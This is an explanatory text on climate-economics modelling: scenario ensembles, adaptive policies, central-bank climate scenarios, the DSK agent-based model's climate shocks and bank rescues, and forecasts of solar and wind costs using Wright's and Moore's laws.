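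Wessel, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Large Ensemble Exploration of Global Energy Transitions Under National Emissions Pledges*, used about 900 times fewer runs but a far more detailed model. GCAM, a process-based IAM, calculates prices and quantities for energy, land and water in 33 regions. They varied eleven factors, including national pledges, investment risk, technology costs and carbon removal, and ran all 5,760 combinations. Large economies and developing regions tended to have the worst economic outcomes, with expensive electricity or power stations that closed early. Higher investment risk in some regions changed the path of emissions cuts worldwide. The results show which regions current pledges are likely to burden most, but they do not rank policies.

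Rennels and colleagues do rank policies. In their study, the damage functions that led to the highest regrets produced the most harm when combined with a high-emissions economy. Experts disagree about both the damage functions and future emissions.

### Policies that change course

A policy is more likely to work in many futures if it can change. An *adaptive policy* has a first step, a *signpost* that officials monitor, and a *trigger*, which is the signpost reading at which they take the next step. For example, Robalino and Lempert's carbon tax rose every year but fell back to its starting level in a recession. Their subsidy ended once the technology had either captured enough of the market or clearly failed.

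The best-known large example is a study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states finished testing the river's management in 23,508 futures. Using scenario discovery, the analysts found that the lower basin was vulnerable if the long-term flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. They then simulated managers who monitored two reservoir levels and the previous five years of flow, and who added conservation, reuse or desalination projects whenever a reading fell below its trigger. More sensitive triggers led to fewer shortages but could cost more, and none of the plans considered was enough in the driest futures.

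*Adaptive pathways* extend the idea to a map of successive choices. For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it stops being good enough and which measures could follow it. Suppose a flood barrier can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise and its replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, construction has to start at 30 centimetres, so planners make that the trigger. If the rise speeds up to two centimetres a year, the barrier becomes inadequate after only ten years of construction, and the city is unprotected for the ten years until the replacement is finished. Setting a trigger therefore requires a forecast of how fast conditions will change, although a much more limited one than a forecast for 2100.

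This is a more serious problem for emissions than for flood defences, because climate sensitivity takes so long to infer from temperature that a government waiting for a warming trigger may act too late. Technology costs and market shares give quicker signals. In 2016, Edmundo Molina-Perez tested seven international policies for spreading clean energy in futures that combined 12 climate models with 300 sets of technological assumptions. No policy was best in every future, so he looked for the conditions under which governments should switch from separate national carbon taxes to shared funding. In most futures where clean technology spread poorly to emerging economies, none of the seven policies met both the cost limit and the climate target.

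### The scenarios central banks use

Banks and insurers mostly use scenarios written by others. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, has published scenarios since 2020. Its 2024 edition has seven long-term scenarios, which range from an orderly transition to net zero by 2050, through a delayed and abrupt transition, to a "hot house world" in which governments keep their current policies. *Improving accuracy, complexity and policy relevance* (Gong, Minooei Fard and Tahri, 2025) counts 127 central banks and supervisors in the network and notes that they use IAMs for climate stress tests.

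The NGFS takes its energy and emissions paths from GCAM, MESSAGE and REMIND, three process-based IAMs. As Gong and colleagues explain, a modeller typically starts with a path for the carbon price, runs the model, and adjusts the price until emissions meet the target. The result is the cheapest route to the target for an economy in which supply equals demand and, in many of these models, investors foresee the whole century. The NGFS then uses a macroeconomic model to turn the results into projections of output, inflation and interest rates, which a bank can use to estimate losses on its loans.

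Actuaries have criticised the results as far too mild. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and climate scientists at the University of Exeter complained that financial firms were reporting small losses even for a hot house world. They blamed damage estimates that leave out tipping points, sea-level rise, migration and conflict, and users who do not understand what the models omit. The campaign group Finance Watch made a similar complaint that year. The criticism matters because insurers in Britain and the European Union must hold enough capital to survive a loss with a one in 200 chance of occurring within a year, and a stress test based on a central estimate of damage is much weaker than that.

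The actuaries recommended a *reverse stress test*, in which a firm assumes it has been ruined and works backwards to the conditions that could have caused it, much as RDM analysts do with a failed policy. The firm does not need to estimate the probability of ruin, but it still has to decide which causes are credible enough to prepare for.

The NGFS has always presented its scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts. Its 2024 edition sharply raised its estimate of the damage from warming, but relied on estimates by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz that have since been retracted. Even sound estimates would have met only part of the objection, because raising the central estimate does not account for tail risk. A set of scenarios covers that risk only if at least one of them describes an outcome in the tail.

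### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The argument over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios is at least 25 years old. When the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would have to guess the odds themselves, and would do so less well than the experts. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can estimate their odds as a physicist would, and that assigning probabilities would give a false sense of certainty.

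Van Vuuren and colleagues side with the developers. Some economists produce probabilistic emissions projections, including those used to calculate GIVE's social cost of carbon. Van Vuuren and colleagues find these projections valuable but say that they require judgements "not widely shared across the community". They also warn readers not to treat the Medium scenario as the most likely. Medium excludes every pledge that governments have not yet backed with policy, and assumes that governments will add no further policies for the rest of the century.

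Readers can easily misinterpret scenarios that have no probabilities attached. Anyone who gives the seven scenarios equal weight will conclude that the world has a three in seven chance of following one of the three low-emissions paths. That figure only reflects the designers' choice to study three versions of a low-emissions future, and it would have been two in six if they had chosen two.

Scenario designers still make vague judgements about probability when they leave out the numbers. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to judge the extreme scenarios less likely than those in the middle. Dropping SSP5-8.5 was also a judgement of this kind.

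Whether probabilities are useful also depends on who is deciding. Governments negotiating a global agreement are choosing the emissions path, so it makes little sense to give them odds on their own decision. A city planning a sea wall has almost no influence over world emissions and has to plan for whatever path they take. Without odds, its engineers will either prepare for the worst scenario, which may be very expensive, or use the middle one as a forecast.

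One compromise is to let planners start with their own probabilities and see how evidence would change them. Evan Bloom did this for the Colorado River in 2015. In one simulated future, the river's flow declines severely. A planner starts with a 50% belief in a moderate decline, 25% in a severe one and 25% in neither. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "neither" but still can't tell whether the decline is moderate or severe. Bloom's plan specifies the investments for each case, so planners who start with different probabilities can see in which decade, and after what evidence, they would have to build different things.

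## How does an agent-based model turn climate shocks into economic crises?

The scenarios that actuaries criticised as too mild start from average losses, and an average cannot show which firms go bankrupt. In an invented example, a bank has lent 90 to each of 100 firms. Each firm has assets of 100, so its net worth is 10, and losing 10% of its assets bankrupts it. The bank's capital is 720, which is 8% of its loans and the minimum its regulator allows. Climate damage then destroys assets worth 200, with the losses either spread evenly across all the firms or concentrated in four of them.

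| | Every firm loses 2% | Four firms lose 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage | 200 | 200 |
| Firms ruined | 0 | 4 |
| Bank's loss on its loans | 0 | 160 |
| Bank's capital afterwards | 720 | 560 |
| Most the bank can lend | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Each ruined firm has 50 left to repay a debt of 90, so the bank loses 40 on each. It can now lend 2,000 less, ten times the original damage. Firms that suffered no damage may be unable to borrow, and if they stop investing, the firms that sell them machines lose orders. A damage function for total output, like the one in DICE, gives the same result in both cases. Five years of evenly spread damage would still ruin all 100 firms at once if they could not rebuild their wealth.

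### One quarter in the DSK model

The most developed agent-based IAM is the "Dystopian Schumpeter meeting Keynes" (DSK) model, which Lamperti, Dosi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Faraway, so Close*. The name refers to Joseph Schumpeter, who explained growth by innovations that drive out old firms, and John Maynard Keynes, who explained unemployment by a lack of demand. Unlike ENGAGE, DSK includes the harm that warming does to firms. Each run covers 2000 to 2100 in 400 quarterly steps.

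Firms that make consumer goods begin the quarter by forecasting demand from their recent sales. If they have too few machines to meet it, they order more. They also replace an old machine if the new one pays for itself quickly enough:

price of the new machine / (unit cost with the old one − unit cost with the new one) ≤ b

Here b is the longest payback time the firm accepts, and the unit cost is

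wage / labour productivity + energy price / energy efficiency

Firms pay from their own cash first and then borrow. The bank caps its total lending and lends first to the firms with the most wealth relative to their sales, so the weakest firms may get no loan.

The firms that make the machines spend a fraction of their past sales on research. One random draw determines whether the research succeeds, with better odds for firms that spend more, and a second determines the size of the improvement. A successful firm multiplies its productivity by one plus the improvement. Firms can also copy competitors whose technology is close to their own.

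Production needs electricity. Renewable plants cost nothing to run, so they operate first, followed by fossil-fuel plants, cheapest first, until supply meets demand. The last plant switched on sets the electricity price. When the power company needs more capacity, it builds renewable plants only if their construction cost is low enough compared with the cost of running a fossil-fuel plant.

Customers gradually move to firms with lower prices and fewer unfilled orders. A firm leaves the market when it runs out of cash or customers, and a new one replaces it. Emissions from factories and power plants enter a carbon cycle model in which plants and oceans absorb less carbon as the planet warms. In simulations without climate damage, the world is on average 4.5 °C warmer by 2100 than it was before industrialisation.

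At the end of the quarter, the computer draws climate shocks that differ from firm to firm. A shock can reduce a firm's labour productivity or energy efficiency, or destroy some of its machines or unsold goods. For example, if a firm pays a wage of 20 and each worker makes 10 units, labour costs 2 per unit. A 10% loss of productivity raises this to 2.22. The firm then has to charge more than competitors that suffered smaller shocks, and it loses customers to them in the following quarters.

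### The distribution behind the shocks

The shocks come from a beta distribution, which gives values between 0 (no loss) and 1 (total loss). Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and the average loss is a / (a + b). (This b has nothing to do with the payback time.) In DSK, both numbers depend on the climate:

a = a₀ × (1 + ln T)

b = b₀ × σ₀ / σ

T is warming in degrees, σ is the standard deviation of temperature over the previous decade, and σ₀ is its value at the start. The table uses invented starting values of a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 100.

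| Warming | Temperature variability | Average loss | Chance of losing more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | As at the start | 1.0% | 0.003% |
| 2.7 °C | As at the start | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| 2.7 °C | Doubled | 3.8% | 3.1% |

From the first row to the last, the average loss roughly quadruples, but the chance of a loss large enough to ruin a firm in the opening example rises more than a thousandfold. In DSK itself, the average shock grows from 1.0% in 2000 to 5.4% in 2075, then falls slightly to 4.8% in 2100. The fall may come from how the model measures variability. DSK's climate equations contain no random weather, so σ mostly reflects how fast the planet is warming, and the tail shrinks when warming slows.

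The beta distribution doesn't have a fat tail in Weitzman's sense, although Lamperti and colleagues say it can account for fat-tailed climate risks. No firm can lose more than it has, and the probability of large losses falls almost exponentially. Any catastrophe in the results therefore has to come from what firms and banks do after the shock.

### Which kind of damage hurts most?

Lamperti and colleagues ran the model 100 times for each kind of damage, with no climate policy. They define a crisis as a fall in output of more than 5% in a year.

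| What the shocks damage | Growth per year | Likelihood of a crisis | Unemployment | Output in 2100 compared with no shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.21% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 100% |
| Unsold goods | 3.16% | 18.6% | 13.1% | 98.9% |
| Energy efficiency | 3.05% | 17.5% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| Machines | 2.91% | 23.4% | 13.8% | 74.4% |
| Labour productivity | 1.27% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 15.1% |
| Labour productivity and machines | 0.82% | 26.0% | 21.0% | 10.4% |

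Damage to machines mainly makes the economy unstable. Firms borrow to replace them, and the debt makes firms more fragile when demand falls. Unemployment rises only a little, partly because firms that have lost their best machines need more workers. Damage to labour productivity instead raises costs, lowers wages and demand, and leaves machine makers with less money for research. In these runs, the economy does fairly well for the first 25 years but eventually stagnates, with high unemployment.

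Lamperti and colleagues also ran DSK with the damage function from the 2013 version of DICE, which subtracts losses from total output. With this function, output in 2100 was 5.6% lower than without climate change. They attribute the far larger losses in the table to interactions between firms, because the average shock is about as large as the losses in DICE.

That explanation is incomplete. The DICE formula alone removes about 5% of output at 4.5 °C, so the same firms, bank and power company add almost nothing to a loss that falls on output as a whole. The result depends on where the loss enters the model, because innovation in DSK multiplies existing productivity and damage to productivity can carry over into every later generation of machines. Growth of 1.27% a year instead of 3.21% is enough to explain the whole 85% loss after a century. DSK's labour damages therefore act like a cut in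 the growth rate, whereas damages in DICE reduce the level of output.

Estimates based on past temperatures imply smaller losses. Bilal and Stock's estimate of a permanent loss of 2–3% per degree would mean a loss of about 9–14% at 4.5 °C. Even the 22% per degree that Bilal and Känzig estimate from global temperatures would compound to a loss of about 67%. Nobody has observed an economy at 4.5 °C, so neither estimate rules out a loss of 85%, but the average shock in the DSK model is not enough to support that result.

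The simulated economy is also very unstable even without climate damage. Its likelihood of crisis is then 12%, although world output has not fallen by 5% in any year since 1950. Shocks that cause crises in the model might not cause them in a more stable economy.

### Banks and public debt

The first version of DSK had a single bank. For *The public costs of climate-induced financial instability*, Lamperti, Bosetti and colleagues (2019) gave it ten, of different sizes and with different customers. The most that a bank can lend is

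capital / [τ × (1 + β × bad loans / total assets)]

where τ is the capital requirement, 8% in the simulations, and β measures how much more cautious a bank becomes when it holds bad loans. In the opening example, with β at 1, the bank's limit would fall to about 6,900 instead of 7,000. If a bank's capital falls below zero, the government immediately provides new capital.

This version draws its shocks more simply, setting each firm's loss to the DICE-2016 loss plus random noise that does not grow with warming. Warming raises the average loss but not the spread around it, so a lengthening tail cannot explain the rise in bankruptcies. Lamperti and colleagues assumed rapid growth and very high emissions, and ran each case 500 times.

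| | No climate damage | Labour productivity | Machines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Likelihood of a firm's insolvency within ten years | 15.2% | 32.4% | 38.8% | 47.1% |
| Bank rescues per decade | 9.1 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 22.6 |
| Cost of rescues per year, as a share of GDP | 10.3% | 15.7% | 14.6% | 25.0% |
| Average public debt, as a share of GDP | 83% | 155% | 138% | 177% |

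Climate damage makes bank rescues 26–148% more frequent. *Beyond climate economics orthodoxy* (Lamperti and Roventini, 2022), an overview of research with DSK, gives the upper figure as 248%, but this seems to be a slip. With both kinds of damage, there are 2.48 times as many rescues as without climate change, an increase of 148%. By the end of the century, public debt in these runs exceeds 400% of GDP, compared with 85% without climate damage.

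To find out how much the banks contribute to the slowdown, Lamperti and colleagues repeated the simulations with a government that takes over every bad loan, so that firms' bankruptcies never weaken a bank. Growth still slowed, but by about 20% less (95% range 5–43%). Of the 1.4 percentage points of growth lost in the table, the banks would account for roughly 0.3.

Lamperti and Roventini explain that mild damage to machines early in the century leads firms to invest more to replace what they have lost, which raises growth and makes banks safer for a while. Later the losses become large enough to bankrupt borrowers. Stricter rules for banks help only a little. If banks can lend too freely, firms borrow for investments that fail, but if the rules are too tight, firms have to rely on their own unsteady profits. Rescuing banks costs least when the rules are somewhere in between, and warming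 raises the cost of setting them too loose or too tight.

The increases are more informative than the levels. Even without climate change, each of the ten banks needs a rescue about once a decade, and the rescues cost 10.3% of world output every year. Lamperti and colleagues compare this with the historical record, in which 3.5 countries a year had a financial crisis and each spent an average of 12% of its own GDP. But if a typical country produces one two-hundredth of world output, those crises cost about 0.2% of world GDP a year, a fiftieth of the model's figure. The researchers concede that their baseline may have too many crises. They also point out two omissions that could make crises too rare. The model's banks do not lend to one another, so one bank's failure cannot bring down another, and the power company does not borrow from them.

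In a scenario of sustainable development with lower emissions, climate damage raises the number of rescues by only 9% and firms' insolvencies by 33%, although public debt still averages 250% of GDP in 2100.

*The DSK stock-flow consistent agent-based integrated assessment model* (Reissl, Fierro and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the model that records every loan, deposit and payment in one complete set of accounts. Each debt is therefore somebody else's asset, and money cannot appear from nowhere or vanish. The 2019 test in which the government takes over all bad loans would look different in this version, because it ignored what the loans cost the government. Complete accounts let researchers follow a loss from a firm to its bank and then to the public budget, but they do not make the rules for how firms and banks behave more realistic.

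### When climate policy is the shock

A sudden rise in energy prices can bankrupt firms much as a heatwave can. Wieners, Lamperti and colleagues (2022), in *Macroeconomic policies to stay below 2°C with sustainable growth*, used DSK to compare policies that might keep warming below 2 °C. They extended the model so that factories burn fuel directly but can switch to electricity. According to Lamperti and Roventini, carbon taxes that less than doubled the price of fossil fuel had almost no chance of meeting the target on their own. Much higher taxes cut emissions, but investment fell and bankruptcies and unemployment rose.

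| Policy | Emissions from energy | Emissions from industry | Long-run growth | Financial stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, constant carbon tax | Slightly lower | Unchanged | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| High, constant carbon tax | Much lower | Lower | Much lower | Much worse |
| Ban on fossil fuel, subsidies for renewable plants, electrification standard | Much lower | Much lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |
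| The same package with a low carbon tax | Much lower | Much lower | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Both packages slightly reduce growth in the short run. The subsidies increase the government's deficit, but the low tax pays for them. Lamperti and Roventini conclude that there is no trade-off between ending emissions and economic growth. This conclusion depends heavily on how firms in the model respond to prices, but not on the disputed shocks, because the policy runs leave out climate damage. Fierro, Reissl and colleagues, in *Safeguarding macro-financial stability under carbon pricing and rapid energy transition*, have since linked DSK to WITCH, which represents the energy system in more detail.

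Climate damage can itself help or hinder the switch to clean energy. In a 2020 study that Lamperti and Roventini summarise, shocks to energy efficiency made the switch much less likely. Firms needed more electricity for the same output, and the power company met the demand with fossil-fuel plants, which were cheaper at first. Those plants then attracted most of the research money and stayed cheaper. Shocks to labour productivity made the switch more likely, but they did so by shrinking the economy, which reduced demand for electricity. Renewable plants run first, so their share rose as demand fell, and research moved towards them.

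### Planning for the 99th percentile

Governments also have to choose a policy without knowing the climate sensitivity. In *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026) compare four types of policymaker in DSK, testing each with five policy mixes. The types differ in whether they base policy on the expected climate sensitivity or on its 99th percentile, a value with only a 1% chance of being too low, and in whether they revise the policy as estimates improve or keep to the original plan.

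In the simple feedback model from Roe and Baker, fitted to the IPCC's 2021 range, the 99th percentile of climate sensitivity is nearly 7 °C, compared with a best estimate of 3 °C. A government that plans for the 99th percentile can allow far fewer emissions for the same temperature limit than one that plans for the best estimate. This rule resembles the worst-case rules for ambiguity, except that it ignores the most extreme 1% of the distribution.

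Revising the policy matters very little unless the true climate sensitivity is very high. Romero-Wilcock and Wieners expect it to matter even less the longer governments delay adequate action. One likely reason is that climate sensitivity can be inferred only slowly from temperature. The choice of policy instruments matters more for both warming and the economy, and it also determines what a government gives up by planning for the worst.

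An earlier master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Optimal Policy Under Uncertain Climate Sensitivity in an Agent-Based Model*, shows one such trade-off. It tested the same four types of policymaker with a carbon tax alone and with one that put half its revenue into renewable energy. Only planning for the 99th percentile was effective in meeting the Paris goals. Keeping to that plan reduced warming most, but led to higher expected unemployment than revising it, even when half the revenue went to renewables. This makes sense, because a government that never revises its plan keeps a severe policy even after the evidence shows that a milder one would do.

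The researchers wrote the rules themselves in both studies, so a policy set between the expected value and the 99th percentile might do better than a policy set at either.

### Three other agent-based models

Naumann-Woleske's review compares DSK with three models that divide the world and its losses differently. Karolina Safarzyńska and Jeroen van den Bergh base their model on unequal households, Czupryna and colleagues base theirs on regions, and Gerdes and colleagues base theirs on trade between a rich north and a poor south.

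| Model | Economy | Climate damage | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSK | One world economy | Each firm has its own shock | Improves through firms' research |
| Safarzyńska and van den Bergh | Households with unequal wages and wealth | Losses as in DICE, divided according to wealth | Improves through firms' research |
| Czupryna and colleagues | Ten regions and several goods | Regional losses in farming, labour productivity and capital | Improves at a rate the modellers set |
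| Gerdes and colleagues | A southern region with mines and a northern one that makes machines | Disasters that hit firms in both regions | Improves through firms' research |

Safarzyńska and van den Bergh find that the social cost of carbon in their model rises when wages are more equal. It falls when income from capital is less equal, because more people become poor, the economy shrinks and emissions decline. Poverty can therefore lower the social cost of carbon. These changes in inequality alter the economy that suffers the losses, whereas the work that Bilal and Stock report only gives extra weight to losses among the poor. The banks in Safarzyńska and van den Bergh's model also lend to one another, so it can represent the chain of bank failures that is missing from the 2019 version of DSK.

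The model by Czupryna and colleagues is the most detailed about energy, with seven energy sources. Its regions use up their cheapest coal, oil and gas first, so extraction costs rise and production moves to regions with more left. It has no banks, because households invest in firms directly and receive a share of the profits. In the model by Gerdes and colleagues, southern workers are harmed both by pollution from the mines, which reduces their health and productivity, and by emissions from northern factories, which cause disasters that also hit southern firms.

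None of the four combines DSK's bank failures with separate regions. The combination would matter because losses that look small in a global average could bankrupt the banks of a single hot country.

### What the modellers put in by hand

Lamperti and colleagues call their use of the beta distribution a first attempt and say that other distributions could replace it. Lamperti and Roventini explain that researchers usually choose a₀ and b₀ to match data or to make the average shock follow an existing damage function, such as DICE's or Weitzman's. The dispute over those damage functions therefore also applies to DSK.

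How the shocks are spread across firms matters as much as their average. In the 2019 version, each firm's random noise is independent of every other firm's, although a storm that floods one factory is likely to flood its neighbours too. In the opening example, the bank has 100 borrowers and becomes insolvent once 18 of them fail. If each borrower has a 4% chance of ruin and the failures are independent, the bank's chance of insolvency is less than one in a million. If a single storm ruins either all of the borrowers or none, the bank's chance of insolvency is 4%, even though the expected number of bankrupt firms is still four. Assuming independent shocks may therefore make DSK's banks look safer than they are, although the model's unstable baseline tends to make them look less safe.

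Treating the world as one economy causes further problems. One government rescues every bank, so no country can run out of money while others remain solvent. The model also cannot show workers leaving hot regions or cold regions benefiting from warming. The world buys its fossil fuel from outside the model, at a price its demand does not affect. *DSK Policy Mix*, a set of slides by Bendixen, Lamperti and colleagues, instead calibrates a newer version to the 27 countries of the European Union. Buying fuel from abroad is more realistic for a regional economy, but this version leaves out damage in the rest of the world.

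The most serious weakness is in the rules of behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected that people change how they act when policy changes, so a model with fixed rules can be a poor guide to a new policy. DSK's payback rule has this problem. Suppose a cleaner machine costs 100 and saves 20 a year at today's energy prices. It pays for itself in five years, so a firm that requires payback within four years doesn't buy it. Now suppose the government announces a tax that will raise the saving to 40 from next year, which shortens the payback to three years. A firm that believes the announcement buys the machine now, but a firm following DSK's rule waits until the tax arrives because the rule uses only current prices.

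This may partly explain why gradually rising carbon taxes perform so badly in DSK. Lamperti and colleagues report that their results hold when firms form expectations in other ways, but forecasting next quarter's sales better would not let a firm foresee a tax. DICE has the opposite fault, since its planner foresees everything. Real firms are probably somewhere in between, and they often have good reason to doubt that a government will keep its promises. DSK's rules for climate damage are also rigid. Firms can buy more efficient machines, but they cannot insure themselves, install air conditioning or move a factory away from the coast, so the model may overstate damage late in the century.

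Researchers can add any reaction they think is missing, but each one is another assumption to test. Lamperti, Mandel and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards agent-based integrated assessment models* (2018) that such models are already hard to calibrate and can become too complex for their builders to understand. In earlier versions of DSK, a carbon tax stays in place however many people lose their jobs. *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (2024) adds politics to the model, with two parties, one of which is unwilling to protect the climate, and voters who punish the party in power when unemployment rises. If a policy causes a recession, voters can now bring in a government that abandons the policy.

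## What do the new methods say about the cost of cutting emissions?

Cutting emissions can be costly for the first few years even if it saves money later. Forecasts that extend past trends in technology costs suggest that replacing fossil fuels will probably save money in the long run, but simulations of the whole economy suggest that doing it quickly with a carbon tax can first cause unemployment, inflation and bad debts. Most cost estimates cover several decades, whereas voters who turn against a climate policy in a recession are responding to its cost over the next few years.

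### How models underestimated solar power

In 2015 Farmer and colleagues complained that IAMs all but ruled out a clean energy system cheaper than a dirty one. The falling cost of solar power strongly supports their complaint. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that made solar 80% cheaper, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

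Many IAMs let costs fall with experience, but their builders add limits, such as a minimum cost or a maximum speed of construction. Without these limits, a planner with perfect foresight might install solar panels faster than anyone could make them, because in these models low costs encourage building and building lowers costs. But solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the assumed minimums, and Way and colleagues point out that such limits always make clean technology look more expensive.

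### Wright's law

The link between building and cost goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplane production by Theodore Wright. Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = c₁ × (cumulative production)^−w

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and five doublings cut it to about a third (0.8⁵) of its starting level. Each doubling requires as much new production as everything made before it, so costs fall more slowly once the market is full.

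A rival rule, a general form of *Moore's law* for computer chips, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. The two rules are hard to tell apart using past data. If cumulative production doubles every two years, for example, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a 10.6% fall per year.

### Forecasts with error bars

A planner also needs to know how wrong such a forecast might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law by treating cost as a random walk with a trend:

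log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + μ + random shock

They estimate the trend μ, and the typical size of the shocks K, from the last m yearly changes. The variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is then roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which moves the forecast further from the actual value every year.

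Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates, using only the six most recent years of data at each date. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as the formula implied, because a good or bad year tends to affect the next one. Once they allowed for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the real one well, although at the longest horizons technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast.

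Solar panel costs fell by an average of about 10% a year over 33 yearly changes, with a K of 0.15. The median forecast is a fall from $0.82 a watt in 2013 to $0.15 in 2030. The simple formula implies about a 1% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013, and allowing for persistent shocks raises this to 5%. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median because the average eventually rises without limit as the horizon lengthens. The small chance that costs are really on an upward trend comes to dominate the average, much as rare disasters dominate Weitzman's averages.

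*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) derived a similar formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 products and technologies. Wright's law forecast about as well as Moore's law. Production of most of these goods has grown so steadily that knowing how much firms produced adds little to knowing the date. The tests also assume future production is known, whereas a real forecaster would have to guess it.

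### The cost of a new energy system

Way and colleagues used the Wright's law method to estimate the cost of supplying the world's energy up to 2070. They applied it to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For coal, oil and gas, they assumed that prices fluctuate around a long-run average, because after inflation these fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago.

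"Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition" compares three scenarios. Fossil fuels largely disappear by about 2050 in the Fast Transition and by about 2070 in the Slow Transition, and they continue to dominate in the No Transition scenario. In 2050 the energy system costs about $5.9 trillion a year with a fast transition and $6.3 trillion with none. Over the whole period, the fast transition saves an expected $12 trillion in present value compared with no transition at a discount rate of 1.4%, and $5 trillion at 5%. The chance that it is cheaper is about 80% whatever the discount rate, which is unusual in climate economics. The calculation leaves out climate damage, so it doesn't depend on the value of harm centuries from now.

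A slow transition saves less than a fast one because the world keeps buying fossil fuels for decades. Relying mainly on nuclear power would cost about $25 trillion more than no transition. By comparison, the IPCC's 2022 assessment estimated that keeping warming below 2 °C with more than 67% probability would reduce world output in 2050 by 1.3–2.7%.

The 80% is a probability about costs, given a particular pace of building. Way and colleagues don't forecast that pace, which avoids the old objection to putting odds on human choices, but they still give odds for costs, which planners cannot choose. In *Crystal ball to foresee energy technology progress?* (2022), a comment published with the study, Evelina Trutnevyte wrote that the study reopens the discussion about probabilistic methods in energy and integrated assessment modelling.

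### Solar and wind

Way and colleagues imposed no floor costs because they knew of no evidence for any. Farmer, one of the four researchers, has since found some. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, an updated version of a 2025 working paper, break down the cost of electricity in dozens of countries:

cost per megawatt-hour = (I × C + O) / Y

A megawatt-hour of electricity costs (C × I + O) / Y, where I is the cost of building one kilowatt of capacity, C is the share of that cost that investors must recover each year, O is the kilowatt's yearly running cost and Y is its yearly output in megawatt-hours. For example, if each kilowatt of a solar farm costs $1,000 to build and $10 a year to run, and produces 1.2 megawatt-hours a year, its electricity costs $75 per megawatt-hour when C is 8% and $142 when C is 16%. Differences in the cost of capital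 explain about a quarter of the variation in solar costs between countries and 40% of the variation in wind costs, so expensive credit can make clean power costly even in a sunny country.

Since 1990 solar panels have become about 12% cheaper each year, and so have the other parts of a solar farm, including installation. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If these trends continue, solar power will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wind will cost $43 and eventually approach a floor of $35. If costs instead fall with cumulative production, as Wright's law holds, and construction slows as the market fills, solar will reach $12–15.

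The wind floor of $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 already looks doubtful. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, electricity from new onshore wind farms cost an average of $33 per megawatt-hour in 2025, compared with $44 for solar. The figures are not strictly comparable, because China built three-quarters of the new wind capacity and Chinese turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones. But $43 still seems too high, since other countries can buy Chinese turbines. The earlier solar forecast has been more accurate. Farmer and Lafond's trend implies a median panel price of about $0.30 a watt in 2023, close to the typical cost of $0.26 that Baumgärtner and Farmer give for that year.

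Baumgärtner and Farmer's results also weaken the complaint from 2015. They compared their forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 IAMs. The two agree well for wind. For solar, 85% of the IAM projections are above the median forecast, but much of the difference comes from modellers starting with out-of-date costs. When the starting values are corrected, most of the scenarios agree with the median forecast. The IAMs still cover too little of the uncertainty, and some scenarios have less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has.

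### Grids, failed technologies and causes

The cost of a solar farm's electricity leaves out the cost of supplying power at night, so Way and colleagues add batteries, hydrogen-based fuels for longer storage and a larger grid. The grid costs $670 billion a year in 2050 with a fast transition and $530 billion with none, but cheaper energy more than makes up the difference. Hydrogen is the weakest part of the estimate. Its error bars are the widest because electrolyser costs have a short and volatile history, and the system needs it when there is little sun or wind.

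A second objection is that the forecasters tested their method only on technologies that had improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which nobody forecasting at the time would have had. They report that their basic results are not sensitive to which data they include, but the test cannot show how well a forecaster would have identified the improving technologies in advance. This matters less for solar, wind and batteries, which had improved for decades before 2022, than for a technology such as carbon capture, whose costs have not fallen in 50 years.

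It is also unclear whether building more of a technology makes it cheaper, or whether people buy more because it has become cheaper. Lafond and colleagues leave this question aside, but it matters for policy. If Wright's law describes a cause, a subsidy that doubles cumulative production can cut the cost by 20%, whereas the subsidy has no effect on cost if Moore's law is right.

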